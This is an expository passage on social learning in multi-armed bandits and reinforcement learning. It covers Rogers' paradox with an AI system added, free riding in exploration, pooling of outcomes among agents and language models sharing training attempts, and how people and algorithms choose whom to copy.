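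Rendell and colleagues also found cases where plain copying raised average fitness. This happened when there were only ten possible behaviours, so that a near miss still brought a fairly good reward, and when learning individually greatly reduced an agent's fitness. The gain depended on young agents starting with their parent's behaviour. Successful parents have more offspring, so the behaviour available to copy was better than average.

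Critical learners avoided the collapse, but they did less well when the environment also varied from place to place. In one setting, a neighbour's square was in the same state as the agent's own only about 44% of the time. Copying often failed, so critical learners frequently incurred the costs of both kinds of learning, and conditional learners did better over a wider range of costs.

### An AI system in Rogers' population

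People increasingly learn from AI systems that were trained on what people wrote. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added such a system to Rogers' setting. They simulated 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents with the right behaviour survive each step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. An agent can learn alone, copy a random agent, or copy the AI system without penalty. After every step the AI system is reset to the population average, so an agent that copies it is as likely to be right as the average agent was.

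The AI system did not change the long-run average, which was the same as in a population of individual learners. This held when the simulation made copying other agents less reliable than copying the AI system, or gave it a larger penalty. The result follows from Rogers' algebra, in which the equilibrium depends on the payoff from individual learning, and adding a source with a smaller penalty for copying doesn't change that payoff.

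Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. One made the AI system unavailable whenever an agent could expect to do better by learning alone. Agents relied on it much less, but the long-run average didn't change. Another remedy, critical use, let agents look at the AI system's answer and then decide whether to learn for themselves instead. This raised the average, but by less when the world changed quickly.

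They also varied how often the AI system was updated. Beyond a certain frequency, more updates hardly mattered, but a rarely updated system lowered the average, especially in a fast-changing world.

An AI system that only repeats the average adds no knowledge. Some real systems do more, for instance by running the code they write to see whether it works. In the simulations, an AI system that explored with little effort raised the population's average substantially if it was successful. If it was often wrong, it lowered the average unless the agents used it critically. The exploring system best fits an AI tutor trained by reinforcement, since such a tutor collects results from its own pupil.

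In the last variant, each time an agent learned from the AI system, its chance of learning successfully alone fell by a tenth, so after seven uses it was less than half of what it had been. Even critical learners then settled at a lower average. When they could also learn from other people, at a larger penalty, they shifted towards people and the average stayed high. The simulation assumes the size of this effect on learning alone, which was not measured in people.

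### Who pays for exploration

Rogers' snerdwumps don't plan, and natural selection determines how many of them copy. Economists have also studied agents that plan. This line of research, called strategic experimentation, began with Bolton and Harris (1999) and continued with Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005). *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the usual setting. Several agents face the same two arms, one of which has a known payout. They live forever, see each other's actions and rewards, and value early rewards more than late ones. They explore, but each would rather leave exploring to the others.

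Suppose a tutor's usual lesson works seven times in ten. A new kind of lesson has a 20% chance of working nine times in ten for every pupil, and otherwise works only four times in ten. A tutor needs 20 of its 200 evenings to find out which. On average, it loses 4 correct answers during the test and gains 7.2 over the remaining 180 evenings from the chance of a better lesson. A tutor on its own would therefore run the test, for a net gain of 3.2. But a tutor that waits while its neighbour runs the test gains the full 7.2. Each does better if the other goes first, and while both wait, neither learns whether the new lesson is better.

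If the new lesson has only a 10% chance of being good, a tutor that tests it gives up 5 correct answers and gains only 3.6, so no tutor will run the test for its own pupil's sake. But if a hundred tutors could use the result, together they would gain about 360 correct answers.

This conclusion is milder than Rogers', because free riding removes only part of the gain from having neighbours, rather than all of it. An agent that plans ahead can always ignore its neighbours and explore as it would alone, so they don't make it worse off.

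Banihashem and colleagues add that a population of this kind cannot get stuck on the worse arm permanently, since each agent could eventually find the better one alone. This is true only if the agents are patient enough to keep testing. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones may reasonably give up on the better arm after a run of bad luck.

The tutors can't see each other's results. *Social learning via actions in bandit environments* (Narayanan, 2022) studies strategic experimentation in this setting, where payoffs are private and actions are public. Agents then have to infer each other's results from their behaviour. If a neighbour tries a new lesson for a while and goes back to the old one, the new lesson probably did worse than it expected. If it continues with the new lesson, it may have had good results, or it may have started with higher expectations.

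### Customers who choose only once

Many agents make only one or a few decisions, so they have little reason to explore. Someone who reads reviews, buys one product and leaves a review has no reason to try a doubtful product for the benefit of later customers. *Bandit Social Learning under Myopic Behavior* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyses populations of such agents. Agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier choices and rewards, including a few initial samples of both arms, and pick one of the two arms. If each agent picks the arm with the better average so far, the population acts exactly like one greedy agent.

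The ten-arm example showed that a greedy agent can get stuck, but it was less clear how often this happens when the agents start with a lot of data. It can happen if every initial sample of the better arm gives no reward, but this becomes exponentially less likely as the number of samples grows. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the risk of getting stuck is much larger than this. Unless the initial samples already make the better arm fairly clear, the chance that no agent ever picks it is at least a constant times the gap between the two arms. Agents get stuck whenever the better arm's initial average is somewhat low by chance and the worse arm's average never falls below it, because no agent then pulls the better arm and its average never recovers.

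They also give a short proof for agents that start with correct beliefs about how likely each payout is. Suppose the agents expect one arm to pay 0.6 and the other 0.5, so the first arm's expected lead is 0.1. The lead changes as rewards come in, but correct updating has no bias, so its average over all possible histories stays at 0.1. The agents try the other arm only once the lead has fallen to zero or below. Histories in which that happens can't contribute anything positive to the average, so all of the 0.1 must come from histories in which nobody ever tries the other arm. The lead can't exceed 1, so these must make up at least a tenth of all histories. If the two payouts are independent and could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the untried arm is the better one in some of these histories.

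Every later agent then loses, on average, the difference between the arms' mean rewards, so the population's regret grows in proportion to the number of agents, rather than logarithmically as a lone UCB learner's does.

Moderate optimism doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each agent adds a bonus of √(η/n) to an arm's average, where n is the total number of times the agents have pulled it and η measures optimism. The chance of getting stuck falls exponentially as η rises, but for any fixed η it stays above zero, so regret still grows linearly. UCB avoids this because its η grows with the number of trials, t. With α = 2, η equals ln(t + 1), which is 6.9 after 1,000 trials. Pessimistic agents, which subtract from each average, do no better than neutral ones.

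If even a small fixed share of the population is as optimistic as UCB, regret grows only logarithmically, whether the other agents are neutral or pessimistic. The optimists keep trying the neglected arm, and every agent can see the rewards it gives.

### Users who make several choices

A person who uses an AI system for an afternoon has some reason to try a new style of prompt, because it might improve their next few attempts. In 2026, Banihashem and colleagues showed that a population of such users typically doesn't learn which style is best, even though it might if every user explored a little and shared the results.

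In their model, each user gets a short series of m attempts, each a choice between two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. Users see all earlier choices and rewards, and choose as well as possible for their own series. Each attempt carries a small penalty, and users can skip any of them. They may care about their total reward, their best attempt (as with several drafts of a CV) or their worst (as with driving on autopilot). For any fixed m, if the penalty is small enough, regret averaged over the users' initial beliefs grows linearly with the number of users.

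Suppose a familiar prompt style works 55% of the time, and so many people have used it that this figure is certain. A new style could have any success rate between 0 and 1, all equally likely, so the first guess is 50%. Each user makes three attempts and wants as many successes as possible. (The small cost per attempt can be ignored here.)

- If users made one attempt each, nobody would ever try the new style, because 0.50 is less than 0.55.
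- With three attempts, the first user does try it. The familiar style alone would give 1.65 successes on average. Starting with the new style, and staying with it only if it does well, gives 1.73.
- If that first attempt fails, the estimate for the new style drops to 0.33. For the next user, starting with it would give 0.33 for the first attempt and at most 1.10 for the other two, a total of 1.43. The familiar style's 1.65 is better, so this user doesn't try the new style, and neither does anyone after.

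If the new style works nine times in ten, a single failure has a 10% chance of ending its use for good. Every later user then gets about one fewer success in every three attempts. Users explored somewhat in the three-attempt series, but only until the record became discouraging.

The proof for longer series uses the same idea. After a long enough string of early failures, even m − 1 successes in a row would not make the neglected arm look better than the other one, so no user has a reason to start with it. Longer series need longer strings of failures, so the proven lower limit on the chance of getting stuck shrinks exponentially with m. How fast the true chance shrinks is an open question. Average regret can therefore grow linearly but very slowly. If a population gets stuck once in a million runs, its average regret is linear in theory, but with a few thousand users the loss would be negligible.

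There are exceptions. If each arm's reward is fixed, and each agent makes two choices and cares only about the better one, the first agent tries both arms and every later agent knows which is better. Populations of agents who choose only once can also learn well when there are very many nearly optimal arms, or when the agents are diverse enough that each arm has some agents with their own reasons to pick it. The positive results for diverse agents require strong assumptions about how one agent's rewards relate to another's. Tutors with different pupils would have some of this diversity.

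All these users see more than the free rider in Jung and colleagues' theorem, who sees only actions. They still get stuck, because none of them has enough to gain from trying the neglected arm again. The free rider depends on the learner it observes, which keeps exploring however long the run lasts. An AI tutor with two hundred evenings has more time than a user with three attempts, but its time is still limited. Its designers could program it to explore more than its own pupil's interests justify. If the results were visible, a few such tutors could do for the others what the optimists did in the 2023 model, but they would waste some of their own pupils' lessons.

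## The case for pooling outcomes as well as actions

Agents willing to cooperate can tell each other what they tried and what reward they got, so they don't have to guess what another agent's choices mean.

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked early on whether learners that cooperate do better than the same number working alone. Tan's agents were hunters that chased randomly moving prey on a square grid. A hunter received a reward for catching prey and a small penalty for every move that caught nothing, and it could see prey only within a limited distance. Tan compared independent hunters with hunters that shared one of three things:

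- Sensations: each hunter told the other where it saw prey. This helped hunters that could see far. Short-sighted hunters learned more slowly with it, because they couldn't stay near the prey long enough for the other to learn to catch up.
- Policies: two hunters either used and updated a single policy, or averaged their separate policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps.
- Episodes: a hunter that caught prey sent the other a full record of what it had sensed, done and received. The other replayed the record as if the experience were its own.

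Sharing policies or episodes made the hunters learn faster, but they ended up no better at hunting than those that learned alone. For a tutor, speed matters most. Tan found that neither sharing policies nor sharing episodes was clearly better. Sharing episodes is more flexible, because hunters with different eyesight can still use each other's episodes.

Final performance did differ when catching prey took two hunters. Hunters that kept track of their partners sometimes started slowly, but they ended up performing better than independent hunters ever did.

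### How cooperating learners split the exploration

If the arms are the same for everyone, a pull is equally informative whoever makes it. By the estimate given earlier for the ten arms, a tutor with 200 evenings has to try the 0.7 lesson about 34 times, so a hundred tutors working alone would try it about 3,400 times in total. If they pool every result, they have 20,000 trials and need to try that lesson only about 64 times in total, less than once each.

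Lai and Robbins' formula, applied to all the arms together, gives a rough loss of 33 correct answers over the year for a lone tutor and about 61 for the whole pool of a hundred, or 0.6 per tutor. A real pool would do somewhat worse because the tutors teach at the same time. On the first evening, all hundred have to choose before there are any results, and a random choice loses 0.51 correct answers on average.

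*Social Learning in Multi Agent Multi Armed Bandits* (Sankararaman, Ganesh and Shakkottai, 2019) gives a general comparison between learning alone and pooling all actions and rewards. With K arms and a gap of Δ between the best two, an agent on its own has regret of order (K/Δ) ln T after T trials. If n agents broadcast every action and reward, each agent's regret falls to order (K/(nΔ)) ln T, and no other form of cooperation can improve on that rate.

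However, pooling outcomes doesn't make agents explore. The customers in the 2023 model by Banihashem and colleagues saw every earlier result and still got stuck on the worse arm. The hundred tutors get the full benefit only if they follow a rule such as UCB, which keeps testing uncertain arms for the group.

### What a few free results are worth

A learner can gain a lot from seeing only a small part of what others find. *Bandits with Side Observations* (Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet, 2018) studies an agent that plays a bandit but, on a fraction ε of trials, also sees a reward from an arm it didn't pull. An example is a gambler who occasionally sees how someone at a nearby machine is doing. For any ε above zero, the agent can keep its regret below a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the run.

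Even a greedy agent makes a finite expected number of mistakes if the results it receives without pulling an arm itself cover all the arms in turn. Early bad luck on the best arm then averages out, and the chance that a worse arm still has the highest average shrinks exponentially with the number of results.

With two arms, this simple method has regret of order 1/(εΔ). Degenne and colleagues found a better algorithm, with regret of order ln(1/ε)/Δ for each inferior arm, and proved that no reasonable algorithm can do much better. If free results drop from one trial in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the limit for the simple method rises a hundredfold, while the limit for the better algorithm only doubles.

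The benefit takes time to appear. Regret can still grow logarithmically until about 1/(2εpΔ²) trials have passed, where p is the share of outside results that come from a given inferior arm. Suppose a tutor receives one outside result every ten evenings, from a random one of the ten lessons. For the 0.7 lesson, the formula gives 1,250 evenings. With an outside result every evening, this falls to 125, which is within the school year.

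An agent that can choose an arm and get results from it without pulling it should do this early and for the worst arms, because it would lose the most reward by trying those itself. For example, a tutoring agent that can request results gains most by requesting them for lessons it estimates to be bad, while one that can only copy needs to observe which lesson its neighbours choose most often. Another pupil still has to sit through the bad lesson to produce the requested results.

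### Passing on only the name of an arm

Broadcasting every reward takes a lot of communication. Sankararaman and colleagues designed an algorithm in which agents send each other only the name of an arm:

1. The agents divide up the arms, so that each starts with a list of about K/n arms and ignores the rest.
2. Each agent pulls the arms on its list in turn for a fixed number of trials. It then sends the name of the arm with the best average to a random agent, which adds that arm to its own list. The agents repeat this step a number of times proportional to ln n.
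3. Each agent then runs UCB on its list, in rounds that quickly grow longer. Early in each new round, it sends random agents the name of the arm it pulled most in the previous round.

The best arm spreads like a rumour, because any agent that has it on its list will probably recommend it. Most bad arms don't spread, so only a few agents have to find out that they are bad. The regret per agent is of order

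((⌈K/n⌉ + ln n) / Δ) ln T + (ln n)³ ln ln n / Δ²,

where ⌈K/n⌉ is K/n rounded up. The last term reflects the reward that an agent loses before it hears of the best arm. With 1,000 arms and 100 agents, and leaving constants aside, the factor in front of (ln T)/Δ is 1,000 for an agent on its own, about 15 with this algorithm and 10 with full sharing. Each agent sends only on the order of ln T messages.

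A recommendation is more informative than an action that a neighbour observes. The sender recommends an arm because its own rewards favour it, while an observed action may be just an experiment.

The algorithm would be poorly suited to the tutors, though. It requires a rough estimate of Δ, and it uses long test periods to make the recommendations reliable. With the settings from Sankararaman and colleagues' simulations, each of a hundred tutors would teach a single kind of lesson for about 2,600 evenings before sending its first message. The method is meant for systems with many options and many decisions, such as networks of sensors.

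The lists of arms in this earlier algorithm can only grow, whereas *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits* (2020) has each agent drop its worst arm whenever a recommended one arrives. If an agent drops the best arm by mistake, later recommendations eventually bring it back. This divides each agent's long-run regret by a factor of order n in any connected network, although agents in poorly connected networks incur more regret early on.

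### Shared experience in larger problems

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policies, agents can't summarise what they know as one average per arm, but they can still train on each other's experience. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another predicts the reward that will follow. Each experience yields a gradient, the direction in which training should change the network's parameters. Their algorithm combines the gradients of different agents.

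They tested it on tasks with sparse rewards, where an agent must do many things right before it receives anything. The agents learned in fewer steps than those trained with competing methods and reached higher rewards. Agents learned some of the harder tasks only if they shared experience. This is a stronger result than Tan's, in which lone hunters eventually caught up. If rewards are rare enough, a lone learner may never find one to learn from.

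Agents don't have to share every experience, because they can learn little from those that went as predicted. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they share the most surprising ones, meaning those whose outcomes differed most from what the agent had predicted.

### Language models that train on each other's attempts

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

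When one model fails to solve a problem, another may have solved it. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, trained two small models separately and compared their failures. When the weaker model failed all eight attempts at a problem, the stronger one solved it 47.9% of the time. The weaker model solved 18.7% of the problems that the stronger one failed in all eight attempts, so even the stronger model had something to gain.

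*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models should share. The paper comes from Gensyn, a company that runs a network in which volunteers train models on their own computers. In a controlled experiment, eight copies of a small model trained for 2,000 rounds on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In each round, every copy learned from attempts at eight questions, some made by itself and the rest by other copies.

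| Own questions per round | Questions from others | Total reward, all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

An even split between a copy's own attempts and outside ones almost doubled the total reward. With a larger share of outside attempts, the total fell and performance swung up and down. Amico and colleagues suggest two reasons: the better copies trained on the mistakes of the worse ones, and the common pool deteriorated because every copy took more from it than it contributed.

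Some of the gain in this comparison may come from filtering rather than sharing. Each copy discarded questions from other copies when all attempts had scored the same, since it could learn nothing from them, but it couldn't do the same with its own questions. In a public trial with thousands of participants and no filter, the same small model still did better with sharing, but a newer, stronger model did equally well without it.

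The bandit argument that an outside sample is as good as one's own does not hold here, because GRPO is designed for answers that the model itself tends to write. The usual correction weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the learner to its probability under the model that wrote it, but this ratio becomes extreme over a long answer. If the learner gives each token (a word or part of a word) 1% less probability than the writer did, a 700-token answer is about 1,100 times less likely under the learner.

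Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, showed that uncorrected sharing can make models much worse. They trained two versions of a four-billion-parameter model on a common pool of attempts at mathematics problems. The weaker version's average score fell from 63.5% before training to 58.3%, and the stronger version's fell from 78.9% to 69.1%.

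The paper's method, HACPO, uses the average ratio per token, which is 0.99 in the example above. It also scores each model against a standard adjusted to that model's ability and gives more weight to attempts from stronger models. With these corrections, the two versions reached 75.5% and 81.8%. Across three pairs of models, those trained with HACPO scored on average 3.6 percentage points higher than models trained alone with twice as many attempts each.

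Jang and colleagues then tested HACPO on other pairs of models, and in five of six cases it did worse than no sharing, by up to 4.2 points. This suggests that HACPO's gains depend heavily on which models are paired. It doesn't show that the original gains were spurious, since the models differed and Jang and colleagues may have tuned a rival method less carefully.

In GRAFT, a model uses another model's attempts at a problem only if all of its own failed and the other's include both successes and failures. It discards outside answers that are too unlike its own and trains on the rest last. All six models improved, by 2.1 points on average. In one pair, both models beat versions of themselves that trained alone with four times as many attempts per problem. Stored attempts from an earlier training run gave most of the benefit, so the two models didn't have to train at the same time.

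Sharing only failures was not enough on its own. When Jang and colleagues removed the similarity weighting, one model scored 28.7, below the 32.6 it scored without any sharing and the 37.1 it scored with the full method.

When Liu and colleagues mixed in complete attempts, average accuracy fell. The stronger model sometimes gained, but the weaker one fell behind. Liu and colleagues prefer to use a single verified answer after a failure. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the effect of that method ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

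A model's own attempts remain useful for training even when attempts from an outside source are better. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) trained diffusion language models, which produce text by refining it over several passes, on outside attempts. Accuracy peaked at 81.6% when training used only outside attempts and at 92.7% when it also used the model's own.

### What pooling requires of its members

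The members of a pool must be allowed and willing to share. A pupil's results are private, and a company may not want to help its competitors. One answer is to share less, such as only the name of the best of ten kinds of lesson. That name fits into a few bits and contains no test results, although it still reveals something about the pupil.

Another answer is to reward the whole group. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four language-model agents to search for the exit in a branching set of rooms. Each agent searched its own copy and could send messages to the others. All four received the same reward if any of them found the exit, minus a penalty for the amount of text they generated. Communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams succeeded up to 9.4 percentage points more often than the same number of agents searching independently. Rewarding each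 agent only for its own success undermined cooperation. A group reward is easy to arrange if one developer trains all the agents, but competing companies would first have to agree on it.

Rewards must also be comparable across agents. Gensyn's models send the question and the correct answer along with their attempts, so that each recipient can score the attempts itself. This works for arithmetic, but when people give the scores, as with restaurants, one person may give four stars where another would give three. Sankararaman and colleagues count avoiding this problem as a further advantage of sending only the name of the best option.

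Finally, the tasks must be compatible. The bandit theorems assume that every agent faces the same arms, and a correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct for every model. The corrections in HACPO and GRAFT deal with models that differ in skill or style, but not with learners that need different answers. Suppose quizzes work 90% of the time for most pupils but 50% of the time for one. Each result from the other pupils then makes that pupil's tutor more confident in the wrong success rate.

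## Whether actions alone can guide a learner whose goals differ

A tutor with an unusual pupil can be misled by watching its neighbours as well as by pooling with them. Even if quizzes don't suit its pupil, it repeatedly sees its neighbours choose them, and at first it has no results of its own to weigh against their choices. If it followed CountGreedy, which always copies the observed learner's most frequent choice, it would give quizzes all year.

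### When a neighbour's choices carry no information

Jung and colleagues represent each agent's goals as a fixed list of weights and each arm as a list of features. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the agent's weight for it. For example, a lesson might have 0.4 for competition and 0.2 for reading. A pupil who thrives on competition but struggles with reading, with weights of 1 and −0.5, would get a reward of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The features vary randomly from pull to pull, so agents still have to learn each arm's average.

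The simplest example has two arms and two agents. If the agents are tutors and the arms are lessons, one lesson always scores 0. The other, a quiz, has a single feature, which is +1 on some evenings and −1 on the rest. The tutor's own pupil has a weight of +1. The tutor is in one of two worlds and doesn't know which.

| | Chance that the feature is +1 | Weight of the neighbour's pupil | Quiz's average for the neighbour's pupil | Quiz's average for the tutor's own pupil |
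|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1/3 | +1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| World B | 2/3 | −1 | −1/3 | +1/3 |

The two worlds are identical for the neighbour. The quiz scores +1 a third of the time in both, so the neighbour behaves the same way and, if competent, soon avoids quizzes. The tutor should also avoid quizzes in world A, but should give only quizzes in world B. Watching the neighbour can't help the tutor decide, even if the tutor sees the neighbour's rewards and knows its algorithm.

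The tutor has to find out by giving quizzes itself. In world A, each quiz loses 1/3 on average. If the tutor gives too few, its results won't reliably distinguish the worlds, and in world B it loses 1/3 on every evening without a quiz. Jung and colleagues proved that in at least one of the worlds its regret after T evenings is at least

(ln(T/12) + 1) / 2.

That is 1.9 after 200 evenings and 3.1 after 2,000. These amounts are small but grow without limit, whereas a free rider with the same arms as a competent learner can keep its regret below a constant.

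In this example, the tutor could identify the world from the neighbour's avoidance of quizzes if it knew the weight of the neighbour's pupil. But a second example shows that knowing the weights isn't always enough when rewards are hidden. It has four lessons and two neighbours, whose pupils have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tutor's own pupil is an equal mixture of the two, with weights of about (0.71, 0.71).

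Each neighbour has a favourite lesson that averages 0.33 for its pupil in both worlds. The mixed lesson averages 0.33 for the tutor's own pupil in one world and −0.33 in the other. For the neighbours' pupils it averages 0.24 or −0.24, which is worse than their favourites either way. The fourth lesson always scores 0. The neighbours test every lesson equally often at the start of each epoch, then use whichever scored best until the epoch ends. Unless unlucky test results mislead them, they act the same way in both worlds. The tutor therefore can't tell from their actions whether the mixed lesson would be its best choice or its worst, and its regret is again at least logarithmic.

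This result depends on the neighbours testing all lessons equally. If they used UCB, they would in the long run give the mixed lesson about 34 times as often in the good world as in the bad one, because the number of pulls of an inferior arm is inversely proportional to the square of its gap (0.10 in the good world and 0.57 in the bad one). A tutor that knew the weights of the neighbours' pupils could learn a lot from this difference. The theorem therefore shows only that hidden rewards can make watching useless in some cases.

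A watcher that has both the weights and the rewards can again achieve constant regret, provided that its own weights are a combination of the others' weights and the others try every arm often enough. In the four-lesson example, the tutor adds the two neighbours' averages for the mixed lesson and multiplies the sum by 0.71, so the estimate is 0.71 × (0.24 + 0.24), or about 0.34. But this is pooling, and it also requires a numerical description of every pupil.

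Inferring a neighbour's estimates from its actions doesn't solve the problem either. The methods of Guo et al. and Petriconi et al. recover how much better one lesson is than another for the neighbour's pupil, but the tutor still doesn't know whether its own pupil is similar.

### What watching can still save

A good lone learner achieves logarithmic regret anyway, so these theorems don't imply that watching others is harmful. They also don't rule out that watching reduces regret early in the run, when a learner knows almost nothing.

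Suppose a neighbour's favourite among the ten lessons is the best for the tutor's pupil half the time, and is otherwise no better than a random lesson. On the first evening, a random lesson gives 0.39 correct answers on average, and the neighbour's favourite gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.39, or about 0.65. If the favourite is bad, the tutor finds out after a few wrong answers and has lost little by trying it first.

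Experts with different goals can also show which arms are good for nobody. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) studies a learner that sees which arms a set of experts chose. Each expert did what was best in its own circumstances, which the learner can't see, and the learner's circumstances come from the same distribution. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, its average regret is at most √T multiplied by the sum, over all ordered pairs of arms a and b, of

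√(r(1 − r)) × (√p(a) + √p(b)), where r = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)).

Here p(a) is the share of experts that chose arm a. If the experts' choices are spread evenly over ten arms, the sum is about 28. If 90% of them chose one arm and 10% chose another, it falls to 0.76. Arms that no expert chose add nothing to the sum, because the learner can ignore them.

This works only if the pupil resembles someone in the records. If a pupil's best lesson suits no one else, a tutor that ignores unpopular lessons would never teach it. The experts must also have finished learning, but the tutor's neighbours may still be experimenting.

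### How people choose whom to copy

People often have to learn from others whose success they cannot see. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of students in a large food court. Someone who sits down for a long meal at one food truck probably likes the food, so a student who sees this may try the same truck.

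In their first experiment, 682 people in groups of one to six steered figures around a screen, looking for a small, slowly moving area that earned points. They could see where the others were but not whether they were scoring. In the second half of the game, people playing alone scored 0.17 on average, and those in groups of six scored 0.23. Simulated players that copied someone at random, or moved towards the middle of the group, scored below 0.20 in groups of up to six. Only a model in which players inferred others' success from their movements could explain the size of the human gain. Speed was good evidence of success, since people moved about half as fast when they were scoring.

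In a second experiment, 28 people played among figures that the researchers controlled. Participants tended to head for figures that had stopped, but only when they themselves weren't scoring. A third experiment had a more complex landscape of scores and different controls, so that players who had found a good place spun on the spot instead of stopping. In the noisier version, players settled for lower scores, so spinning was weaker evidence of success, and those who copied tended to copy people in worse places.

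The scoring area in the first experiment was the same for everyone, but at a real food court, a long meal shows only that the food suits the person eating it. Similarly, always following the majority works when everyone has the same best option, but *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* describes it as a severe handicap when the best options differ.

Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, tested people whose rewards differed. Groups of four searched grids for high rewards, with 14 choices per round. Each person's grid was different but correlated with the others at about 0.6, so good squares tended to lie in the same region for everyone, while the best square differed. Unlike the tutors, participants saw the others' rewards as well as their choices.

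Witt and colleagues compared three ways of learning from others: choosing popular squares more often, raising the value of squares where others did well, and treating others' results like one's own, but as less reliable. In simulations where successful strategies spread, the third took over completely from every starting population. It also best described how people behaved. They searched near squares that had given others high rewards, often choosing an adjacent square instead of the same one.

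People discounted others' results more than was optimal in the simulations, and those who relied more on those results earned more. When the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.1, a model that ignored other people fitted best. In a second experiment, participants earned more and explored uncertain squares less in rounds where they could see the others.

A person who sees only others' choices can compare them with their own preferences. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* describes an experiment in which participants first saw what others chose among items with visible features. They then had to choose between items with hidden features, knowing only which ones the others had picked. The only reliable way to earn rewards was to copy someone whose earlier choices suggested similar preferences.

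People also adjust whom they copy by trial and error. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 participants, in which people changed how they learned from others based on the rewards they got. A reinforcement learner can do the same by treating the choice of whom to follow as another bandit problem.

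### Learning from rewards whom to follow

Karimian, Mirzaei and colleagues, in *Who to Learn from*, built such a learner. It keeps a preference, a number that starts at zero, for itself and for each agent it watches. On each trial it picks itself or another agent with probability proportional to e raised to the corresponding preference. If it picks itself, it uses its own bandit method. Otherwise, it pulls the arm that the chosen agent has pulled most often.

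It then compares the reward R with its average reward so far, R̄. Every agent whose latest action matches the one the learner took has its preference changed by

α(R − R̄)(1 − π),

where π is the chance that the learner would have picked that agent and α sets the speed of learning. The preferences of the other agents change by −α(R − R̄)π. With three equally likely agents, α = 0.1 and a reward 3 above average, an agent that made the same choice gains 0.2 and one that didn't loses 0.1. After a reward 3 below average, the signs reverse. The learner can therefore judge several agents with one pull, and it needs no rewards but its own.

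The method can follow changes in other agents' skill. In one test, the learner watched 100 agents that acted at random and four whose skill changed over time. One of the four chose the best of ten arms 80% of the time by trial 80. Another improved more slowly but was always right from trial 200, and the learner switched to it at about that point. A third started out 90% right and got steadily worse, and by about trial 90 the learner valued it little more than the random agents.

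Large crowds of random agents make an expert hard to find because some of them match a good choice by luck. Watching others gave a considerable gain over learning alone when there was one expert among ten random agents and 100 arms. It gave no gain with one expert among 100 random agents and only ten arms, because finding the expert was harder than finding the best arm. A tutor with ten kinds of lesson and several hundred mostly irrelevant neighbours would face a similar problem.

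Karimian and colleagues compared their preference method mainly with OUCB, a version of UCB from Zong and colleagues (2020) that uses the average behaviour of all observed agents. The preference method had lower regret with one other learner and ten arms, but OUCB did better when 100 random agents were added. Random choices are spread about evenly over the arms, so even one competent agent shifts the average slightly toward the best arm. With 100 arms and the same agents, the preference method did better.

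### Scoring others by free energy

The preference method can identify which agents are worth following only after rewards arrive, and it ignores how uncertain the learner is about each arm. Mirzaei and colleagues instead compare each agent's behaviour directly with the learner's beliefs. Their score, free energy, comes from physics, where it measures the balance between energy and disorder. Researchers have also used it to model decision-makers who lack the resources to think through every option.

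To score an agent, the learner looks for a compromise policy. This should be close to what the agent does, close to the learner's own Thompson policy, and decisive, meaning that it puts most of its probability on few arms. The best compromise has a simple formula, so each trial takes four steps:

1. The learner calculates its own Thompson policy p, the probability that each arm is the best given its own rewards. It does this by drawing repeatedly from its beliefs and counting how often each arm has the highest draw.
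2. It estimates the policy q of each observed agent from a running tally of that agent's actions, in which recent actions count more. It then mixes in a little of the even policy, so that no arm has a probability of zero.
3. It gives each agent a score of −c log Z, where Z is the sum over all arms of p(a) q(a)^(1/c). For its own score it uses p in place of q.
4. It follows the agent with the lowest score. If that is itself, it plays Thompson sampling. Otherwise it pulls arm a with probability p(a) q(a)^(1/c) / Z.

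The constant c, which was 0.5 in the experiments, determines how much weight the learner gives its own beliefs. Suppose there are three arms and the learner's Thompson policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). One observed agent has the policy (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With c = 0.5 the exponent 1/c is 2, so

Z = 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.325,

and the score is −0.5 ln 0.325 = 0.56. The following table compares this agent with one that prefers the second arm and with the learner itself, both now and after the learner has become more confident.

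| Policy | Score when p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Score when p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Agent at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.81 | 1.59 |
| The learner itself | 0.92 | 0.16 |

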